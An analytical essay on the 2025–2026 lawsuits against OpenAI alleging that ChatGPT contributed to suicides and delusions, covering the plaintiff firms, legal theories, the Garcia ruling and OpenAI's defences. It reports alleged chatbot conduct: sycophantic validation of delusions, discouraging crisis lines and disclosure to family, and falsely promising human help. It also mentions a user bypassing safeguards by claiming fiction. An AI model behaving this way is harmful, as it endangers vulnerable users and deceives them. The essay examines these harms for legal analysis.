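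In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to one of those clients, known as KGM, in a suit against Meta and YouTube. The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* says that Rachel Lanier, the firm's managing attorney, co-led the trial team. The firm was founded in 1990, has long worked on asbestos and other product cases, and says it has won more than $20 billion for clients. It joined only one of the seven November suits, the Shamblins'.

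The KGM verdict shows that a jury can accept this kind of argument, but that case was about social media. Frances (2026), in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, wrongly counts it and another verdict against Meta as "victorious court battles against Big AI".

The Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit now called Tech Justice Law, became involved in chatbot cases after Megan Garcia contacted its founder, Meetali Jain, in May 2024. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming infatuated with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). In October 2024, Jain's group and Bergman's firm filed what they call the first wrongful death suit against an AI company. By November 2025, they had six cases pending against Character.AI. The company has since settled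 with the families who sued over harm to minors.

Edelson PC writes on its website that when AI companies began hurting people, "the playbook didn't exist. So we wrote it." But according to the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, Jain's group began preparing the Raine suit in the summer of 2025, building largely on its Character.AI work, and then teamed up with Edelson PC. The group helped with every part of the original complaint but no longer represents the Raines. Each side has an interest in claiming credit for the case, but the Character.AI suit did come ten months before the Raines', which was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI.

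The plaintiffs in the November suits blame the same five features of GPT-4o as the Raines do, probably in part because Jain's group was reusing its own work.

### "AI injury attorneys" and other newcomers

Darian DeCruise, who says ChatGPT convinced him he was an oracle, hired Benjamin Schenk, whose firm bills itself as "AI Injury Attorneys", according to Farivar's *Lawsuit* (2026). No such specialty existed a few years earlier, and the label is advertising rather than a professional qualification. Larger and better-known firms have also joined:

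- Hagens Berman, a class-action firm that dates from 1993, sued OpenAI over a murder-suicide.
- Matt Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, opened a firm in February 2026 and announced a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft the next month. His client, Rita Chesterton, is a college official who says ChatGPT fed her delusions about autism. As attorney general, Platkin had joined or led suits against Meta and Discord (Blackburn, 2026, *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*).
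- Susman Godfrey, the firm behind Kristie Carrier's complaint, has worked with both Bergman's firm and Jain's group, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*.
- McKool Smith, a trial firm, joined Jain's group in October 2026 to represent Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

Other firms have added chatbots to the list of products they bring suits over. The website of Cory Watson, an Alabama firm, advertises suits over chatbot harm as well as hernia mesh, pressure cookers, weed killer and Ozempic. AWKO Law's *AI-Induced Psychosis* has a section on why that phrase "Works as a Legal Construct", which openly presents the term as useful in litigation.

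### Who pays for a suit like this?

Most people could not afford to pay lawyers by the hour to sue OpenAI. The lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight suits for trial would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath, and reviewing terabytes of records.

Plaintiffs' firms usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client wins. AWKO Law's *AI Personal Injury Lawsuits* tells prospective clients that they pay nothing upfront and that the fee comes out of the settlement or verdict. Wisner Baum likewise says "No Fees Unless We Win".

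Lawyers working for a contingency fee lose money on hopeless cases, so they have a reason to turn them down. But that reason gets weaker when many cases share the same evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence about OpenAI costs $6 million to collect and each client's own case costs another $50,000. A winning client gets $3 million, and the lawyers take a third of it, or $1 million.

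| Situation | Cost per case | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One case alone | $6,050,000 | Loses money even if victory is certain |
| 50 cases that split the shared cost | $170,000 | 17% |
| A latecomer that pays nothing towards the shared cost | $50,000 | 5% |

Even the strongest case may not be worth bringing alone, yet a firm that joins later can profit from cases it expects to lose nine times out of ten. Judges can reduce this problem by making later firms help pay for the shared work.

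### How do the firms find clients?

Some clients come to the lawyers after seeing news of an earlier suit. Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people had contacted her group since May 2024, roughly 80% of them men. Bernard and Hendrix count 16 suits that the group and its partners had filed against OpenAI by mid-October 2026. Even counting the six Character.AI cases, fewer than one in ten contacts would have led to a suit. The lawyers may have screened cases carefully, but some people may not have wanted to sue, and others may still be waiting.

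Firms also advertise. Edelson PC offers free, confidential consultations through a form on its website. The Social Media Victims Law Center invites readers to start a "Free AI Chatbot Harms Case Review" below its press release about a mother's suit over her child's death.

Two law firms take responsibility for the broadest pitch to potential clients, a page by Waite (2026) on the website Top Class Actions. Waite asks whether the reader or a loved one relied on an AI platform such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Grok and suffered physical or emotional harm within 60 days. The question does not cover whether the chatbot wrote anything harmful. Many ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the product were harmless, so this question will reach grieving families whose loss had nothing to do with a chatbot.

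At least one firm, RDCY, is more careful. Its *AI Chatbot Injury and Wrongful Death Lawyers* warns that "Not every troubling AI conversation creates a legal claim" and says lawyers have to examine the person's complete chat history.

### Why does it help to be early?

The ChatGPT suits are becoming a mass tort, in which many people sue separately over harm from the same product. The judge in such a case usually appoints a few lawyers to run the shared work for everyone, and these lawyers can have a great deal of power. In an unrelated mass tort, *Plaintiff and Defense Leadership Appointments* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2025) put lead counsel and a committee in charge of all decisions, "strategic, procedural, and/or substantive", for every plaintiff. If they disagree, lead counsel decides. A family in such a case may have little say over which witnesses to question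 or which arguments to make first, even if it chose its own lawyer.

In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the California suits, approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers jointly proposed. It has four co-lead counsel, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. Rachel Lanier is one of the co-lead counsel. Schulman told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

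Firms with early cases have an advantage in getting lead lawyer positions, because they already have experts, documents and a working theory. Lead lawyers can usually ask for extra pay out of what other plaintiffs recover. This gives firms a financial reason to file quickly, on top of any wish to help their clients.

Early cases also help set the price of a settlement. In *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades*, a profile from the legal magazine Lawdragon that his firm reposted, Jay Edelson says that cases in unsettled areas of law are riskier and "hard to value". When the November suits began, no case over harm from a chatbot had gone to trial, so neither side had a verdict to use in bargaining. The first awards will probably influence what other plaintiffs are offered. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore want the most sympathetic client with the most damaging chat log to go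 first, while OpenAI would prefer to begin with someone who was clearly ill before using the chatbot.

The November plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their petition that mass torts almost never settle unless a court has first grouped the cases, and that they were already investigating dozens of other potential claims. A larger group puts more pressure on OpenAI to settle, regardless of how strong each case is.

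### Where do the firms differ?

Edelson PC presents its suits as separate investigations, "not cookie-cutter cases", and says its in-house lab tests chatbots and takes AI systems apart to see how they work. The Raines also opposed grouping their case with the others. The day after they sued, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reported that their lawyers planned to put OpenAI's conduct on trial and prove that it had rushed GPT-4o to market for money.

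This strategy suits a family with a long and damaging chat log. A family like the Raines has a good chance of standing out to a jury, and more to lose from waiting for dozens of other cases. A plaintiff with less evidence of their own, such as Amaurie Lacey's father, gains more from sharing evidence about what OpenAI knew. But the firms differ less than Edelson PC's slogan suggests. Edelson now says it represents dozens of families in AI cases, including relatives of people shot at a school in British Columbia, and it has a client recruitment form like the other firms.

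Some of the lawyers also want more than money for their clients. Chesterton's suit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to display prominent warnings and stop ChatGPT from validating delusions. Edelson PC says it has advised California's governor's office on chatbot safety laws and trained hundreds of federal judges on AI. In the Tech Justice Law (2026) press release announcing the October suits, Radu Lelutiu of McKool Smith said that "the AI arms race must be stopped", a goal well beyond what a judge could order in these cases.

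A lawyer's campaigning aims can conflict with a client's interests. A lawyer who wants a public trial to expose OpenAI's internal records may represent a bereaved parent who would prefer a private settlement. Character.AI's settlement gave the families a result without a trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. The lawyer's duty is to the client, even if the cause would gain more from a verdict.

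### Do the fees help families or attract weak claims?

The best argument for contingency fees is that hardly any of these suits would exist without them. Hannah Madden says she came out of psychiatric care deep in debt, and Jacob Irwin lost his home. Neither could plausibly have paid for dozens of depositions. Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, argues that lawsuits are the only real check on AI companies because the companies' lobbying has blocked regulation. That is too strong, since several states have also sued OpenAI, though the private suits came first.

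Advertising and shared costs may bring in people whose illness or loss had other causes. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist whom Frances interviewed, says lawyers are already advertising for clients, and he expects more suits. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist in the same interview, expects both sides' experts to dispute causation case by case. Weak claims can also hurt other plaintiffs, because they take up the court's time and, if a settlement pays out a fixed total, may leave less for people with strong evidence.

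There is no good public evidence yet on how many of the suits are weak. The number of suits is little evidence either way, because a successful advertising campaign would increase it whether or not the claims were sound.

Judges in mass torts often make plaintiffs hand over basic records early. In these cases, the obvious records are the full chat log and the medical history, which would quickly expose any claim based on harmless chats. Unless OpenAI still has copies, this requirement would be harder for the Laceys, whose son deleted most of his chats.

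## What legal claims do the suits make, and is ChatGPT a product?

The suits mostly make the same kinds of claims that people have long brought over cars, medicines and power tools. Two of these, the strict liability claims, apply only if ChatGPT is a product. If a court decides that it is a service, the plaintiffs can still sue for negligence, but they have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

*Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, Tech Justice Law's complaint over Alice Carrier's death, includes every claim in the table below except negligence per se. Four of the November suits, those over Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, include that claim, according to the petition attached to the Superior Court of California's order.

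| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Must ChatGPT be a product? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | The design was defective and was a substantial factor in the harm | Yes |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew of, or that science at the time could have revealed, and this contributed to the harm | Yes |
| Negligence, in design or warnings | OpenAI owed the user reasonable care and failed to take it, which caused harm | No |
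| Negligence per se | OpenAI broke a law meant to protect such people from such harm, and the harm followed | No |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI did business in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent way | No |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act caused the death, and the relatives lost support or company | Only if it rests on strict liability |
| Survival | The dead person had a valid claim of their own | Depends on that claim |

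### Two tests for a defective design

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product, used in a foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

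The California Supreme Court made the risk-benefit test easier for plaintiffs in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which everyday experience tells jurors how safe a product should be. OpenAI can argue that people have no settled expectations about how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user. The Shamblins can reply that nobody needs expert help to know that a chatbot should not praise a suicide note.

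Applying the first test, Carrier's lawyers write that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", but they do not describe Alice as deluded. They probably took the sentence from another case. Their complaint contains a better example. After Alice called crisis lines useless, ChatGPT agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" for people like her and told her it would not push the idea that night. Few consumers would expect that from a product whose maker advertised its safeguards.

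### Should ChatGPT stop when a user describes a suicide plan?

Several plaintiffs say OpenAI should have built a hard stop, meaning software that ends the conversation when it turns to suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Shamblins' complaint, lists this among the safer designs that they propose, along with better ways to get help to a user in crisis. (The firm also writes that the parents sued without lawyers, although three legal groups represent them.)

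The consumer expectations test is a poor basis for arguing that ChatGPT should have a hard stop. A user may well expect ChatGPT not to encourage suicide without expecting it to end the conversation. Even the March 2024 reply to Alice that her lawyers call appropriate did not end the chat.

The risk-benefit test suits the plaintiffs better. Zane Shamblin's last conversation lasted more than four hours, and ending it when he first announced his plan would have prevented every harmful reply after that. A hard stop also doesn't depend on the model's judgment late in a long chat, where OpenAI admits its safeguards can weaken. It seems to have been feasible, too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the Raines' allegation that OpenAI could already identify and stop dangerous conversations.

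The main drawback of a hard stop is that it removes good replies as well as bad ones. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 56% of replies to suicidal messages were helpful and about 10% were harmful. Replacing all of these replies with a hard stop would have removed about 5.6 helpful ones for every harmful one, so it would have done more good than harm only if the average harmful reply did more than about 5.6 times as much damage as the average helpful reply did good. That is quite possible, since a single reply may contribute to a death, but the logs are a small and unrepresentative sample.

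Other costs are harder to put a number on:

- Someone who already feels unwanted, as Alice did, may take the sudden end of a conversation as another rejection.
- Users may learn to hide their plans, start a new chat or switch to another chatbot.
- False alarms would cut off novelists, nurses and bereaved parents.

A narrower design would avoid some of these drawbacks. ChatGPT could stop the ordinary conversation once a user describes a suicide plan, but keep the window open and offer a direct connection to a crisis counselor. This looks better than GPT-4o's behavior or a blank screen, though there is little good evidence on any of these designs. The lack of evidence may hurt OpenAI more than the families, because under *Barker* the company would have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks.

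Carrier's lawyers want ChatGPT to end a much broader range of conversations than those about suicide plans. In one passage they ask for it to automatically end conversations with "self-harm content", a rule that could have cut off the March 2024 exchange they praise.

### Warnings and reasonable care

The lawyers say that OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependence, harmful replies, the limits of its safety features and the special danger to vulnerable people. According to McGuireWoods, the Shamblins argue that such warnings would have made their son more skeptical and led him to seek help from people.

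It is hard to show that a warning would have helped someone in a crisis. Carrier's lawyers write that Alice knew ChatGPT was not sentient but felt the connection was real anyway, so a notice that it was only software might not have changed much. Warnings would probably have done more for Allan Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT whether he was deluded, because a notice that long chats can produce confident nonsense would have answered his question.

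Parents of minors have a simpler argument: if they had known of the danger, they would have kept their child off the app. Megan Garcia argued this in her suit against Character.AI over her son's death, and Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim proceed in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). The Raines and Amaurie Lacey's father can make the same argument. It is weaker for parents whose children were adults, because those parents could not have taken ChatGPT away.

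The negligence claims concern OpenAI's conduct, whether or not ChatGPT is legally a product. Carrier's lawyers say a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o thoroughly before launch, made suicide prevention a clear priority in its rules and built in hard stops. Evidence of a rushed launch therefore matters more here than in the strict liability claims, where a carefully tested product can still be defective.

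The plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI owed its users a duty of care. In Garcia's case, Conway was not persuaded that Character.AI had the kind of duty a hospital has to a patient in its custody. But she accepted that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that it could control that risk. OpenAI's position is similar, since it could retune GPT-4o whenever it wanted.

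A newer suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), adds a claim for "negligent undertaking". Under this rule, a person who has no duty to protect someone but starts to do so anyway can be liable for doing it carelessly. The theory would fit the Shamblins' case well, because ChatGPT repeatedly promised their son that a human would come, and none did.

### Criminal laws in civil suits

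Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to help, advise or encourage someone else to commit suicide, if the person does so "deliberately". The four families who plead negligence per se say OpenAI broke this law. If they can show this, and that the law was meant to prevent what happened to their relatives, California courts presume OpenAI was negligent unless it can justify or excuse what it did.

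Because these are civil claims and not prosecutions, the families do not need a criminal conviction, and nobody goes to prison if they win.

Under section 401(a), the families will struggle most to prove that someone "deliberately" encouraged suicide. ChatGPT is not a person, so they have to attribute the encouragement to OpenAI or its staff. According to McGuireWoods, the Shamblins argue that OpenAI encouraged suicide by designing a chatbot that acted as an unlicensed therapist, kept talking to suicidal users and falsely promised contact with a human. But a company can design a product that might encourage suicide without meaning to encourage it, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die.

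The Shamblins are also the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Sam Altman of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. They allege involuntary manslaughter under section 192(b), which covers some unintended killings, such as a death caused by doing something lawful but dangerous without due caution. The Shamblins would not have to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, but they would have to show that it killed their son even though he took his own life. Section 401 assumes that the person who died carried out the final act, but it requires deliberate encouragement, so neither law easily fits a chatbot company that was careless.

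Garcia's case is of little help because the negligence per se claim that Conway allowed was based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child. She allowed it partly because neither side had properly argued whether the chats amounted to such a simulation.

### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can prove an unlawful practice by showing that the business broke another law. Carrier's lawyers use section 401(a) this way and do not plead negligence per se.

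They also argue that ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license. They quote a legal definition that covers using psychological methods to help people change their feelings, attitudes and behavior, and point to ChatGPT's open-ended questions and "clinical empathy". McGuireWoods calls the Shamblins' version of this claim "unconventional". The definition is so broad that a meditation app might meet it, so a judge would have to limit it. OpenAI never presented GPT-4o as a licensed therapist, unlike the Character.AI characters in Garcia's suit that had labels such as "Psychologist".

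The fraud part of the claim is more conventional. Carrier's lawyers say OpenAI promoted its safety features while knowing they routinely failed. The lawyers will need to show what OpenAI knew before Alice died in July 2025, because the company did not publicly admit until that August that its safeguards were weak in long chats.

### What *Garcia* decided about products

Courts have traditionally treated physical objects as products, but not ideas or words. A reader whose hand is cut by a cookbook's binding may have a product liability claim against the publisher, but a reader harmed by a dangerous recipe usually does not. Conway cites cases in which people blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* or the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* for violence or suicide, and judges refused to apply product liability to the games' content.

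Software may or may not count as a product. Conway also cites a Florida case in which a person hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft said that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

The rulings on social media conflict. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California judge found Facebook more like a service, but did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, a federal judge in California let product claims proceed over particular features of social media platforms, which she compared to parts of a physical object. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversaw California's coordinated state cases on social media, rejected the strict liability claims in October 2023 but let a negligence claim continue. The $6 million verdict against Meta and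 YouTube in March 2026 came out of those state cases, so it supports the ChatGPT plaintiffs' negligence claims more than their strict liability claims.

In May 2025, Conway followed the feature-based approach. Garcia had complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about such defects, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app".

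By that distinction, the allegations about GPT-4o divide roughly as follows:

| Allegation | Design or words? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI turned memory on by default | Design |
| OpenAI's systems took no action after repeated self-harm flags | Design |
| ChatGPT had no hard stop | Design, although a user's words would trigger it |
| GPT-4o used humanlike phrases such as "I'm here for you" | Disputed: Conway counted human mannerisms as design, but users encounter them as words |
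| GPT-4o was sycophantic | Disputed: training produced the tendency, but it shows only in what the model writes |
| ChatGPT told Adam Raine it was wise not to confide in his mother | Words, unless his parents can trace them to a design choice |

This is awkward for the families because their most damaging evidence is what ChatGPT wrote, while their clearest product claims concern the software around those words. They can answer that the design produced the words. Nobody at OpenAI chose what ChatGPT wrote to Adam the way an author chooses each sentence in a book, so his parents can argue that the reply was more like a machine malfunctioning than a writer expressing an idea.

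Conway seems to have found this kind of argument persuasive. She reasoned that the harmful chats "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But the same is true of almost any message a chatbot writes. Taken literally, her reasoning would turn nearly every complaint about content into one about design, and her exception for ideas and expressions would cover very little.

### What *Garcia* decided about speech

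Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but said it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech in the legal sense.

The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected speech, but Conway wanted it to explain how they were alike. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" did so. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person is making an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a large language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

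Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism is partly fair. Readers can find ideas in text even if no person chose each word, and Conway did not explain why that might not be enough to make the text speech. But the company was asking her to dismiss the suit before anyone had examined how its model worked.

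The speech and product liability questions both depend on whether a chatbot's replies are expression, although Conway treated the two separately. If the replies are expression, the company has a free-speech defense and the replies fall outside her definition of a product; otherwise, it loses both arguments. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to argue in the ChatGPT cases that the replies are expression.

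### How far does *Garcia* reach?

*Garcia* is useful to the ChatGPT plaintiffs, but it is a narrow precedent. Conway is a federal trial judge who applied Florida law, so California judges do not have to follow her. She was deciding whether the suit could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The products also differ, since Character.AI let children chat with romantic fictional characters and ChatGPT is a general assistant that most people use for practical tasks.

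No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Chambers, 2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as "confirming" that courts are extending the approach of the social media cases to AI, but one preliminary ruling cannot confirm a trend. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) more carefully says that courts are now "grappling" with terms such as "product" and "defect" that lawyers had earlier applied to social media.

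Two rulings from 2026 let ChatGPT cases move forward without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The February order that grouped the California cases paused all challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) indicates, though, that the dispute was about overlap with related state court cases.

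Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Carrier's lawyers cite it in their complaint. Under this law, OpenAI cannot use that defense, but the law does not establish that GPT-4o is a product or that its design was defective.

Congress could settle nationally whether AI systems are products. According to Rinkerman, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court. For design and warning claims, plaintiffs would have to show a lack of reasonable care, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. But they could also sue over an "unreasonably dangerous" product without proving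 carelessness. OpenAI could argue that the bill would be less necessary if AI systems were already clearly products, though legislators often write existing law into a statute to remove doubt.

### What the plaintiffs are asking for

Carrier's wrongful death claim covers funeral costs and the loss of her daughter Alice's company and support. Her survival claim includes Alice's ChatGPT subscription fees.

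Carrier also wants punitive damages, but only on the claims Alice could have brought, not for wrongful death. California allows these when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. Rinkerman notes that courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew a product was risky but failed to study its safety adequately. OpenAI probably would not owe punitive damages if it merely failed to think of testing for emotional reliance, but it might if staff asked for those tests and an executive refused.

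The Unfair Competition Law is the basis for most of the changes that Carrier wants a court to order. A judge, not a jury, would decide this part of the case. Her lawyers ask the court to make OpenAI:

- end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods
- refuse questions about methods in a way that users cannot get around
- display prominent warnings about psychological dependence
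- stop marketing GPT-4o and later models without safety disclosures
- submit to an independent audit every quarter

By the time the lawyers filed this list in June 2026, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the orders would mainly affect later models. OpenAI could therefore argue that they are unnecessary. The audits may be the most valuable item on the list, because outsiders have had trouble checking whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

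Earlier in the complaint, Carrier's lawyers ask that OpenAI delete models and training data built from conversations with Alice and other vulnerable users. This request is more drastic than those in the final list, which omits it. Removing one person's chats from a dataset may be manageable, but removing their influence from a trained model is much harder. If OpenAI used such chats to train its current models, a broad order could force it to withdraw or retrain them. A judge would probably want strong evidence of a link to Alice's death before issuing such an order.

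### Why is Sam Altman a defendant?

Executives are not liable for everything their company does, but they can be liable for wrongs they personally direct or take part in. Carrier's lawyers say Altman did this by rushing GPT-4o's launch over his safety staff's objections. They name him in every claim except the one under the Unfair Competition Law.

The case against him therefore depends heavily on allegations for which the lawyers have not yet named a source. Even if they prove that he chose the launch date, they still have to connect that choice to a particular death more than a year later, after several updates to the model. The negligence claims also seem to fit him better than strict liability, which applies mainly to businesses that make and sell products.

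Altman's conduct could help the families win punitive damages from OpenAI, even if he never pays anything himself. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a company generally has to show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it. The families could try to meet this requirement by showing that Altman knowingly overruled his safety staff.

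*Garcia* offers little guidance here. Conway temporarily kept Character.AI's two founders in the case, but the dispute was about whether a Florida court had power over people from outside the state. Altman lives in California, so the families do not face that problem. The title page of *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* also lists ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors as defendants, which goes further than the other early suits. Employees who made decisions about GPT-4o's safety could be liable on the same basis as Altman. Investors would be much harder to hold liable, because investing in a company does not normally make someone responsible for its products.

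## What defences does OpenAI have?

OpenAI set out its main defences on 25 November 2025, when it filed its answer to the Raines' amended complaint. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, blamed his misuse of the product, and invoked its terms of use and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. In 2026, it also argued in suits over two mass shootings that it had no duty to warn anyone about its users.

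A defendant uses an answer to dispute the facts and list its defences, and a demurrer to argue that the complaint fails in law even if the alleged facts are true. Lawyers tend to list every defence they can think of in an answer, because the defendant may lose the right to raise any they leave out. OpenAI may therefore rely heavily on some of these arguments at trial and drop others.

| Defence | Has OpenAI raised it? | Who has to prove it? |
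|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT did not cause the death | Yes, in *Raine* | The family has to prove that it did |
| The user misused ChatGPT | Yes, in *Raine* | OpenAI |
| The terms of use limit liability | Yes, in *Raine* | OpenAI |
| Section 230 | Yes, in *Raine* | OpenAI |
| OpenAI had no duty to act | Yes, in the shooting suits; likely in the suicide suits | A judge decides whether a duty existed |
| The First Amendment | Apparently, in one shooting suit; likely in the suicide suits | Mostly OpenAI |

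### Would the death have happened anyway?

The families must show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause. The California Supreme Court applied this test in an asbestos case, *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997).

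Usually, though, something is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI therefore stresses that Adam had been suicidal for years and had found information on a website and another AI service. The argument works fairly well against the claim that ChatGPT told him about methods, because he could have learned about them elsewhere. It does little to answer the message in which ChatGPT asked him not to leave a sign of his plans for his family to find.

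Even with messages like that one, the families have to prove that a better reply would probably have prevented the death. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California appeals court held that a man could not recover damages for his wife's death from cancer unless she would probably have survived with proper treatment. If the same rule applies here, a jury can award Zane Shamblin's parents full damages if it thinks better replies would have given him a 60% chance of survival, but nothing for his death if it puts the chance at 40%. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so the verdict may depend heavily on which expert witnesses the jurors believe.

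A user's earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. In California, someone who carelessly injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the full injury, but not for the illness the person already had. If Darian DeCruise would have developed bipolar disorder anyway, he could still recover damages for an episode that ChatGPT brought on or made worse, but not for the disorder itself.

### When does a suicide break the chain?

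Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so another person's earlier conduct does not count as its legal cause. The California case that helps OpenAI most is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). An appeals court wrote that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have resisted it, but may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable suicidal impulse.

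The Shamblins point to their son's repeated goodbyes as evidence that he was still undecided, which helps them show that different replies could have saved him. But the same evidence weakens their claim to the exception, because a man who can hesitate for more than four hours does not seem to be acting on an uncontrollable impulse. Joe Ceccanti's case fits the exception better because his widow says ChatGPT drove him into psychosis, though that is difficult for her to prove.

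The families can answer that *Tate* was about people who distress someone in other ways, whereas this case accuses OpenAI of mishandling the danger of suicide itself. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), a patient who had recently tried to kill himself died after going through an open hospital window, and the California Supreme Court let his family's case go forward. A defendant responsible for guarding against suicide can hardly call one unforeseeable. The hospital clearly had that responsibility, but OpenAI will say that OpenAI did not.

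*Tate* also lets a family suing a defendant who intended to cause serious distress show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI intended to distress its users, so this rule is unlikely to help the families.

### Misuse

Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI pointed to its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safety measures.

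To use a misuse defence in California, a company has to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. Showing that the user broke the product's rules is not enough. A furniture maker, for instance, has to expect people to stand on chairs even if the label forbids it.

OpenAI will struggle to meet this standard. It banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm, tested its models on such requests and built classifiers to detect them, so it plainly foresaw this use. Its best point on causation, that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, also weakens this defence, because it would suggest that ChatGPT was responding to a danger OpenAI had expected.

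OpenAI's accusation that Adam bypassed the safeguards is a little stronger, since he did say he was building a character. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* gives both sides of this dispute. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, says Adam used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave. Pretending to write fiction is also one of the most obvious ways around a chatbot's rules, and the family says ChatGPT suggested it.

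### Sharing the blame

Arguing misuse may still lower the damages OpenAI has to pay. Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California juries have been able to reduce a product maker's liability by the user's share of the fault. They would judge Adam's conduct by what can be expected of a 16-year-old, not an adult.

Other people's fault can matter too. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, a defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for things like the loss of a son's company. Suppose a jury sets those damages at $10 million and divides the fault like this:

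- OpenAI: 50%
- Adam: 15%
- People who ignored his cries for help: 20%
- The website and the other AI service: 15%

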